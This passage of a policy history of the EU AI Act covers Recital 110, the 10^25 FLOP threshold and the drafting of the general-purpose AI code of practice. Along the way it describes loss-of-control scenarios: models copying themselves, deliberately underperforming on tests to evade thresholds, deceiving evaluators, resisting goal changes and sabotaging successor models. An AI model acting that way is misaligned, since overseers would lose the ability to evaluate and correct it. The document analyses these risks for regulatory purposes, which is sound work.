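A recital imposes no duty, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles, mainly where an article could mean more than one thing, as the unofficial guide *Recitals* explains. Suppose a provider tests its model for bias, cyberattacks and help with weapons, but never checks whether the model can copy itself. The provider might argue that self-replication falls outside Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk because it involves no customer and so does not spread "across the value chain". The AI Office could answer that Recital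 110 lists self-replication among the systemic risks.

Recital 110 would help much less if the provider had run one superficial test and declared the risk negligible. The dispute would then be about how much testing is enough, which the recital doesn't address.

### Where the wording came from

Most of the passage comes from two earlier texts. The phrase about control is taken word for word from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to on 1 and 2 November. The items on self-replication, weapons, cyberattacks and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city" come almost unchanged from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October. The recital omits some small details, such as the G7's point that offensive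 cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence.

They added the passage between the Spanish draft of 28 November, whose articles and recitals on general-purpose models contain nothing about control, and the ambassadors' approval on 2 February. They most likely added it in January, when the negotiators' staff were matching the recitals to the agreed articles. It is not clear who proposed the wording. According to Bertuzzi, governments were trying to influence the recitals at the time because the articles were closed, but that does not show that any of them asked for this passage.

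France, Germany and Italy had little ground for objecting to this wording. As G7 members that had also taken part at Bletchley, they had accepted it about three weeks before circulating their non-paper. They had even proposed the G7's work as a basis for self-regulation, and that work later helped define the risks in the binding rules.

If the scientists influenced the wording of this part of the Act, it was probably through their earlier warnings, which had helped to put control on the agenda of governments outside the EU process. The joint letters of November cannot easily explain the wording, because they barely touched on control and the words already existed. The October paper is not a likely source either, since it came out only six days before the G7 code, which governments had been preparing since May.

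At least some of the negotiators put other risks ahead of control. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained to the Commission in March 2025 that a draft of the code treated risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. Brando Benifei had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas had negotiated for the Spanish presidency. They called health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy the core of systemic risk, and quoted Recital 110 in support. Their quotation omits the text between discriminatory content and harmful bias, which includes control, weapons and self-replication.

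The letter's signatories were defending rights against a particular draft, so they naturally picked the passages about rights. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, did not sign. Still, the letter is the best evidence of what the negotiators thought they had agreed, and it contains no sign that they had centered the systemic-risk rules on uncontrollable models.

### What the scientists did not get

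The November appeals were modest, and the Act met most of what they asked. Developers had binding duties, the heaviest fell on the most capable models, and self-regulation alone was not enough. The October paper had asked for much more:

| Request in October 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Licences for developing exceptionally capable models | None |
| Power to pause development | No specific power |
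| Government access to models before release | No routine access or approval |
| Independent auditors with access from the start of development | Testing required, but the provider may do it internally |
| Registration of advanced models | Providers notify the Commission of models that meet the threshold |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Existing EU protections extended to breaches of the Act |
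| Legal responsibility for foreseeable harm | Left to other laws |

Most importantly, the rules require providers to notify the Commission rather than obtain a licence. A provider has two weeks to report that its model meets the compute threshold, or will meet it, but does not have to wait for permission to continue. It can then evaluate the model itself, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and release it. The Commission can later order the model off the market, which helps if a product turns out to be faulty but does little if a model has already copied itself elsewhere.

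The Commission had proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU therefore did not meet the request that would have helped the small company in Brno most.

Not all of this was a defeat in December. Neither Parliament's text nor Spain's had included licences or approval before release, so these ideas were hardly under discussion by the time the trilogue began.

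### Whether the letters changed the outcome

Four appeals came out between about 26 and 28 November. Spain circulated a proposal for binding duties on the 28th, and the ambassadors started to approve the new mandate on the 29th. From the timing, Bengio and his colleagues could reasonably have felt that the appeals had influenced the negotiations.

But officials are unlikely to have written the Spanish draft in two days in response to a letter. It fills many pages with definitions, procedures and annexes, and according to its covering note, it merges the two institutions' positions and takes account of the governments' latest feedback. Its main elements also predated the appeals. Negotiators had broadly accepted tiers on 24 October, and the Commission's compromise of 19 November singled out models with systemic risk a week before the first appeal.

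The later changes also have a simpler explanation, which is pressure from Parliament. The additions made in December are close to the demands that Parliament's negotiators had brought to the failed meeting of 27 November. Bertuzzi describes Parliament as united in rejecting an exemption for the most powerful models. A government that wanted any AI Act had to give Parliament something on this point.

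The negotiators' accounts do not credit the letters. Benifei attributed the result to "the European Parliament's resilience". Breton praised the EU's institutions and recalled companies that had wanted to "let developers self-regulate". In a March 2024 interview (Baccini 2024, *Benifei*), Benifei said that the very strong lobbying over foundation models "had no effect". That is hard to accept in full, because the final duties were much lighter than those in Article 28b. Politicians tend to credit their own efforts for a success, so their silence about the scientists is only weak evidence that the letters did not matter.

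Among the negotiators, Benifei told Baccini that the deal protected companies that build on foundation models and need to be sure that these are safe. Breton stressed that developers would share important information with downstream companies, many of them small. This was the central argument of the November letters, but the scientists were not alone in making it. The Council had worked on the same problem since 2022, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance was making the same case. Baracchi Bonvicini (2023), in *The fight for the AI Act is a clear case of defending*, still cited the alliance's support on the day the trilogue opened.

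President Biden's executive order on AI probably helped as well. He signed it on 30 October, the same day that the G7 published its code, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government and used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which reappears in Spain's draft. This made it harder to argue that only Europe would place demands on these companies, or that nobody could say which models were meant. The G7 code weakened the case for binding rules, because it was voluntary and gave the three governments a model for their own proposal.

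The calendar also put pressure on both sides. If the talks had failed in December, the negotiators would have had only a few weeks in early 2024 before the election campaign. France could hope that delay would kill the rules, but Spain wanted a deal before its presidency ended, and no government wanted to be blamed for the failure of a law that the EU had advertised as a world first.

The letters might have had their most direct effect in Germany. One was sent to the German government, whose change of mind in January ended France's hopes of blocking the text. However, that decision came two months after the letter, and the reported cause was Wissing's isolation within the coalition. The letter may have strengthened the ministers who disagreed with him, but no participant is known to have said so.

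There is better evidence that researchers influenced the Act by advising legislators. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that researchers at Stanford University had "played a big role" in helping Parliament to see why it should regulate models as well as their applications. Schaake, who signed two of the letters, was one of the Stanford researchers working on the Act. Months of technical advice to the people writing amendments probably achieved more than an open letter in the last week of November, when most of the options were already fixed.

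ControlAI claims to have helped defeat the exemption. The group did campaign against it, and it did fail, but Parliament's refusal to accept it would probably have been enough. The appeals most likely made it a little easier for Parliament and Spain to hold their positions, and a little more embarrassing for France and Germany to side with two start-ups against some of the best-known scientists in the field.

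## The 10^25 threshold and what scientists have said about it

The 10^25 presumption determines which models normally face the Act's heavier duties. Scientists disagree about whether compute is a sensible criterion and whether the Commission should raise the figure.

### How the law classifies a model

A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the article as it stood in July 2026. The Act leaves the Commission to specify tests for high-impact capabilities, but presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission therefore does not have to prove that such a model is dangerous before the category's duties apply.

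Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before training begins. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission reasons that companies can estimate a large training run's total compute before they start because they allocate computing resources in advance. If the estimate is too low to require a notice, the provider should still track the model's compute throughout the model's life. The notice should give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method.

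The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can also argue that its model exceptionally carries no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, since the heavier duties themselves require providers to assess and reduce the risk. The provider must comply with those duties while the Commission considers its case. If the Commission agrees, they end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

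The Commission judges high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models at the time. The standard therefore rises as models improve, while the 10^25 figure stays the same unless it is amended. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would have had little chance of showing that the model was behind the frontier, but by 2026 a company with a model trained with the same amount of compute might have had a good case.

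The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many businesses and people use it. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

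Autonomy and access to tools are the criteria most relevant to loss of control, because a model needs some of both to copy itself or resist correction. But providers do not have to notify the Commission about models below the threshold, so officials or the panel would have to find such a model themselves.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

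### Counting the compute

Engineers estimate the training compute of a standard language model with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, has 4.05 × 10^11 parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens:

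6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% in such estimates, which would still leave the model well above 10^25. Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10^23, or a twelfth of the threshold.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. The V3 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, far more than Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

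Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed would together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

The harder question is which work to include. The European Commission starts from a broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then excludes several kinds:

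| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose behaviour this one learns to imitate |
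| Any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the researchers something |

### Companies that modify a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could in theory become the provider of a new one. The European Commission says this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the company used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

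A third of Llama 3.1 405B's original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company in Brno fine-tuned that model on 100 million tokens of Czech insurance documents, it would need about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less than the amount that would make it a provider. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

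The rule protects small companies very well, but it is a poor measure of changes in risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse requests for help with weapons, while staying far below the one-third limit. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should consider the effects of smaller ones. But the provider of an open model can do little to prevent those effects.

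### The dispute over compute as a criterion

In November 2023, Bengio argued that an imperfect criterion was far better than no coverage at all. His argument was mainly about getting a law passed. Officials could correct a threshold later, whereas an exemption might have lasted for years. Marcus suggested that a scientific committee could adjust the criterion as technology changed and researchers identified new risks. Lawmakers instead gave that power to the Commission, which the scientific panel advises.

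Hinton and Russell both signed letters supporting the rules, but the passages Marcus quotes from those letters contain no compute figure, and neither scientist is known to have taken a public position on 10^25. In an October 2023 paper with Bengio, they called for safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities. They may therefore see compute as a substitute for capabilities, which governments cannot yet measure well.

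Google objected to using compute to classify models in an October 2023 paper to the negotiators, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that more compute reliably produces a more capable model only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, which they rarely do. Mistral 7B and some of Meta's LLaMA models had performed surprisingly well for their size. Google also pointed out that two models could use the same compute but differ greatly in safety if one developer had checked its data and tested the model carefully and the other had not.

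That last point misses the threshold's purpose, which is to determine which developers have to carry out such checks. Being careful is no reason for a developer to be exempt from showing what it has done.

Google wanted to select models by their performance in tests, although it conceded that nobody had yet established suitable ones. Developers can run such tests only after training at least part of a model, but they can estimate compute in advance. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had warned that capable models might exploit weaknesses in testing. This is a further difficulty for loss of control, because a model could escape a performance threshold by deliberately doing badly in a test, but it could not change the number of operations used to train it.

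Stanford CRFM wanted to base the threshold on a model's effect on society and suggested, for example, counting the high-risk systems that depended on the model. Each system's provider would name the underlying model in an EU register. If nobody could measure impact well enough in time, the law could use other criteria instead.

Lawmakers adopted a small part of this idea. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But this is only one criterion for designation and does not classify a model automatically. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and their co-signatories reminded the Commission that it could designate models for their size and reach as well as their capabilities.

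Hacker and colleagues object to the compute threshold for the same reason they object to the Act's focus on the most advanced models. They also worry that several models could fail together. If banks use different models trained on similar data, the models might all react badly to the same shock, and the training compute of each model would not indicate this risk.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the most careful defence of using compute as the threshold. Both researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They cite research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting data fall as its developer uses more compute. Models with lower error are usually more capable. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without learning a developer's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to stay under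 the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, the threshold exempts most small developers.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for danger. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve attention and which companies must test them. They think the test results should then determine what safeguards a model needs. They judge the Act to be largely consistent with this approach, since crossing 10^25 mostly obliges a provider to notify regulators, evaluate the model and manage its risks.

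Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute tracks risk poorly and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what a threshold can and should do. A threshold used as a filter can still be useful if somebody corrects its mistakes afterwards.

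This is a good reply for harmless models above the threshold, because their providers have good reason to contest the classification. It is less reassuring for dangerous models below the threshold, because their providers gain nothing by drawing attention to them and the Commission may not know enough to designate them. Hooker's warning about obsolescence also depends on how quickly training methods improve, which can't be settled by arguing about the purpose of a filter.

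For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements between August and October 2024. They generally thought that several parties should set thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but they disagreed about the role of training compute.

### Reasoning, distillation and cheaper training

Since 2024, developers have released models that work through a problem at length before they answer. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. A 100-token answer takes about 8 × 10^13 operations, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take a thousand times as many. This reasoning can let the same model solve much harder problems, but it adds nothing to the total computation used in training.

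Compute used to train a model to reason counts toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler had recommended excluding everything after the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. They also reported that changes made after the main run could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The Commission's decision to count later training looks better now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

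Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a parent model, creates a larger gap because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a parent with a trillion parameters and keeps it in-house. The parent then generates a trillion tokens of private training text, at about two operations per parameter for each token, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, although training its parent took five times the threshold.

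The Commission might still be able to regulate the parent model. Its guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others. Producing the training text for a commercial model could fit that description. A company would probably reply that this was development work, which the Act excludes, and the guidelines do not settle the point. This matters for loss of control because the parent is the most capable model in this example and never leaves the company.

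Better training methods have also made a given level of ability much cheaper to reach. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take 216 times less three years later:

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than half of 10^23, the point at which the Commission starts to treat a language-generating model as general-purpose. A developer could in principle match the models the negotiators had in mind and fall outside both categories. The calculation assumes that one average rate held for three years and applied equally to small and large models, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Even a figure ten times higher would be about one-twentieth of the 10^25 threshold.

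Developers reached high capabilities below the threshold well before 2026. In a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a speaker noted that DeepSeek had achieved frontier capabilities with less compute, while many other models had probably crossed 10^25. The speaker proposed adjusting the threshold and adding capability tests, as the Act allows.

### The case for designating ESM3

ESM3, a protein-design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, shows how a potentially dangerous model can fall outside both the threshold and the definition of general-purpose AI. It takes a partial description of a protein, such as part of its sequence and the function it should have, and fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to develop vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, worry that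 it could also help somebody design a biological weapon.

They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the weapon, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They therefore want the Commission to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, so that its provider would have to assess and reduce the danger.

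The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but only if they are general-purpose, which is the legal obstacle for ESM3. The Commission's rough test for that category is more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and officials also gave models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the category.

Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 performs many tasks within biology, and that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. They suggest that the Commission read "generality" more broadly and revise its guidelines to include models with a wide range of abilities in one field. Alternatively, lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to be classified as having systemic risk.

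They wrongly say that the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The 6ND formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an API with safety filters. If so, the small version that anyone can download falls far below even 10^23. This makes it harder to bring under the Act, but it supports the broader complaint that compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised models.

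There is still little evidence that ESM3 is dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on its documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. A designation on this basis would be easy to challenge. ESM3 also has little to do with loss of control, because it completes descriptions of proteins and does not pursue goals or operate other software.

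### Whether to raise the figure

Bengio's position became more specific after he helped lead the drafting of the code of practice. In July 2025, he, Schaake and the other chairs and vice-chairs for the code's safety chapter published a statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

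They asked the Commission to use several tools:

- update the threshold;
- give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- explore criteria other than compute, including capabilities;
- state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised this as a call to increase the threshold. The statement uses the word "updating", but its complaint that too many models would qualify clearly implies an increase. Eight days later, the Commission's guidelines explained how providers could contest the presumption but set no deadline for the Commission's decisions.

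France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bengio, who had opposed both governments in 2023, now agreed with them for a different reason. He and his colleagues wanted to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. This fits the October 2023 paper, which had asked for the closest scrutiny of a small number of powerful systems.

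The number of models now above the threshold is difficult to determine. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported in April 2026 that the research group Epoch AI listed 12 notable models above it. The same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number at more than 30, the latest count available. New releases are unlikely to explain such a large increase in a few weeks, so the two counts probably used different criteria. Both counts are second-hand, and both are of models rather than providers. One company may have trained several of the models, so 30 models could still fit the chairs' expectation of 5 to 15 providers.

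A higher threshold could miss some of the most capable models. Raising it to 10^26, the figure in Spain's draft, would remove the presumption from every model between 10^25 and 10^26, including Llama 3.1 405B. As training methods improve, more of the models in that range could be at the frontier. They could still qualify through their high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would have to prove those capabilities instead of relying on a simple compute test. To meet the chairs' aim of covering the frontier, a higher threshold would work best alongside a test of capability.

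Whether the threshold should rise or fall also depends on the danger in question. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because developers can reach the same abilities with less compute. Better algorithms also allow more small companies to cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that models just above it pose little risk. If loss of control becomes possible at some fixed level of ability, more developers will reach that level every year, and a threshold that rises with the frontier will eventually exempt some of them. If the main danger comes from abilities nobody has dealt with before, regulators can reasonably concentrate on the newest models and relax the rules for older ones as they learn how to manage them.

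The Commission has been slow to decide on the threshold. An internal list of its priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

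## Scientists as drafters of the code of practice, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 the Commission's AI Office asked outside experts to write the first code of practice under the Act. They included Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Daniel Privitera, who had all argued publicly for binding rules in November 2023.

### How the AI Office chose the chairs

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave academics and other independent experts until 25 August to volunteer as chairs. The office would judge candidates on their expertise, independence and ability to run a large drafting process. Candidates had to declare any interests connected with the code, and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid and would take up part of every week until April 2025.

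Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, had followed the 2023 talks closely. In an op-ed shortly before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer (2024) called the chairs' expertise and vision crucial for the future of the rules.

The office appointed 13 people. Four worked on transparency and copyright, among them Rishi Bommasani, who had written the Stanford proposal of 2023 with Schaake and others. The remaining nine wrote the part on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives their backgrounds:

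| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, formerly of DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Technical measures against risks | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Anka Reuel, Stanford University; Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI |

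Several of the nine came from the fairly small field of AI safety policy. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK institute and had been a researcher at Mila, which Bengio directed. Privitera led the writing of an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired. But Ziosi had studied algorithmic bias, and Schaake was better known for her work on technology companies and democracy than for warnings about uncontrollable models.

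The independence test covered interests, not opinions, so the three advocates' earlier campaigning did not obviously conflict with it. Binding rules were also no longer in dispute by 2024, because they were already law. But the chairs' opinions about which dangers were most serious still mattered, because the Act left them a lot of room on that question. None of the best-known opponents of the rules was among the 13.

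### What the chairs could decide

The chairs' main power was writing the text. They had to combine hundreds of comments into a single draft and choose between those that conflicted. The AI Office wanted the result to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while still putting the law into practice convincingly.

The office supervised the work and supplied the first proposal for the list of systemic risks. Samwald's group was then responsible for developing it, while Bengio's group worked on safeguards and security. Bengio therefore cannot take sole credit for the inclusion of loss of control in the code. Recital 110 and the G7's code of conduct had also made the subject hard to leave out.

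The chairs had no vote on whether the code would take effect. The AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, would assess whether it was adequate, and the Commission could then give it general validity throughout the EU. Providers were free not to sign, so the chairs needed a text strict enough for the officials but still acceptable to companies.

### The drafting process

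Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September 2024. They came from AI developers, downstream companies, other industry bodies, civil society and universities. The AI Office had already received almost 430 submissions in a public consultation. Participants could join any of the four working groups. Each group would meet three times, and participants could comment on a draft at the meeting or in writing within two weeks.

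The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). That draft attracted 354 written responses, and the second, published in December, attracted 336. The third came out in March 2025. The chairs missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the code by almost ten weeks and delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. By then more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

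The chairs also met the model providers in separate workshops. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and there were more than ten in all, according to Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*. Siméon Campos, who considers the code a major success, founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risks. He says every Western developer of frontier models took part.

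### From six risks to four

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research, which could speed up development unpredictably;
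- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed the four remaining risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chairs moved automated AI research into the definition of loss of control. They also narrowed manipulation to cases where a model distorts people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant, large-scale harm, and dropped the mention of loss of trust in the media.

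Discrimination went into a second list, together with risks to privacy, free expression, democratic processes and the environment. Providers had to assess a risk on this list only if they could reasonably foresee their model posing it and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities.

The second condition could exclude many risks. Suppose a very capable model consistently rates job applications from women lower than equally good ones from men. The first draft would have required its developer to examine large-scale discrimination. Under the third draft, the developer could argue that much smaller models show the same bias, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. According to Campos, the final text kept the same four risks as the minimum that every signatory must manage.

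### Loss of control in the drafts

The first draft described loss of control in a single line, as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. But the chairs also listed characteristics that could cause systemic risks. Several of these came close to the argument of the October 2023 paper, including self-replication, deception, "power-seeking" and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Lawmakers had left most of these out of Recital 110.

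In the second draft, the chairs changed the name to "loss of human oversight". Participants told them the original was clearer, so the chairs restored it. The new name might also have suggested a narrower problem, since people can watch a system closely and still be unable to stop it.

The third draft's definition was much fuller, covering a model's ability and tendency to act autonomously, copy or improve itself, deceive people, evade oversight and resist changes to its goals. The chairs counted it as deception if a model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. They also wanted companies to test models in ways that made such deception less likely. This directly addressed the warning by Bengio, Hinton and Russell that a future model might feign obedience.

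To illustrate how a company might define an unacceptable level of risk, the chairs described a model that sabotages its successors by corrupting their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in their code.

Some of the third draft's duties began before release. A company would have had to assess risks at milestones during training, for example each time the effective compute had grown two- to four-fold. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model met the threshold, it would also have had to report any significant risks that could arise during development. The chairs gave three examples:

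- security that was too weak for the model's expected abilities;
- a model that could undermine its safeguards or copy itself out of secure storage;
- AI that made the company's researchers five times as productive, or that did work normally done by a leading company's research team at a similar cost.

If a model copied its own weights elsewhere, the company would have had five days to report it. This went considerably further than the Act, whose articles do not mention self-replication. The rules were still weak on models that companies never sell. Signatories did not have to notify the office about models they would not put on the EU market. They only had to "consider" doing so if they used such a model heavily in-house or used it to develop another model for sale.

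### Testing by outsiders

The first draft would have required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators before releasing a model. Companies would also have had to state when a decision to develop or release a model required authorisation from outsiders, including governments. This was the closest any draft came to the licences proposed in the October 2023 paper, although a company could presumably have stated that no authorisation was needed.

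By March, a company only had to describe any outside input into its decisions, and the chairs explained that neither input nor authorisation was required. Under the final text, a signatory similarly describes whether, and by what process, outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute.

The testing rule became more precise but gained more exceptions. From November 2025, before a model went on sale, outside assessors would have had to examine every systemic risk the company had identified. A company could skip this step if it had derived the model from one already shown to be safe, or if the model was at least as safe as another on the market. If it could not find a qualified assessor, it could go ahead without one after allowing for the added uncertainty.

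The chairs explained some of these changes in their notes. Participants had complained that there were too few competent evaluators, so the chairs added the delay until November. Others worried about trade secrets, so the chairs let companies turn down an assessor who would not agree to protect those secrets. Some objected to the AI Office being a possible tester, and the chairs replied that companies could choose any assessor who met the criteria.

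Exempting a slightly smaller version of a model that has already passed is reasonable, but the exemption is less safe for loss-of-control risks. A company would judge similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores, and a model that deliberately did badly would look no more dangerous than its predecessor. The third draft included measures against deception in testing, but they might not have worked.

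The final text kept the requirement for outside evaluators, with similar exceptions. Commenting on Parliament's text in 2023, Maximilian Gahntz had asked what makes an evaluator independent. That question was still unsettled in June 2026, when, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office was asking experts what independence and qualifications it should expect of evaluators.

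### Other changes and who wanted them

The chairs added notes to the third draft explaining what they had changed since December. In these notes, they usually attributed requests to "stakeholders", so it is often impossible to tell whether a request came from a company or a campaign group.

| Change between the second and third drafts | Who asked for it, or the chairs' reason |
|---|---|
| No separate assessment of whether a company had followed its own safety framework | Participants, "in particular providers", who complained of paperwork |
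| New assessments after significant changes, instead of every six months | To avoid unnecessary work |
| Publication of safety documents only where it helps to assess or reduce risks | To match the Act more closely |
| No common scale for comparing levels of risk between companies | It conflicted with companies' freedom to define those levels in different ways |
| Records of serious incidents kept for 36 months instead of 12 | Several participants, who found 12 months too short |
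| Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents | Participants who wanted clearer timing |
| A ban on retaliation that also covers companies with fewer than 50 employees | Participants who noted a gap in EU whistleblower law |

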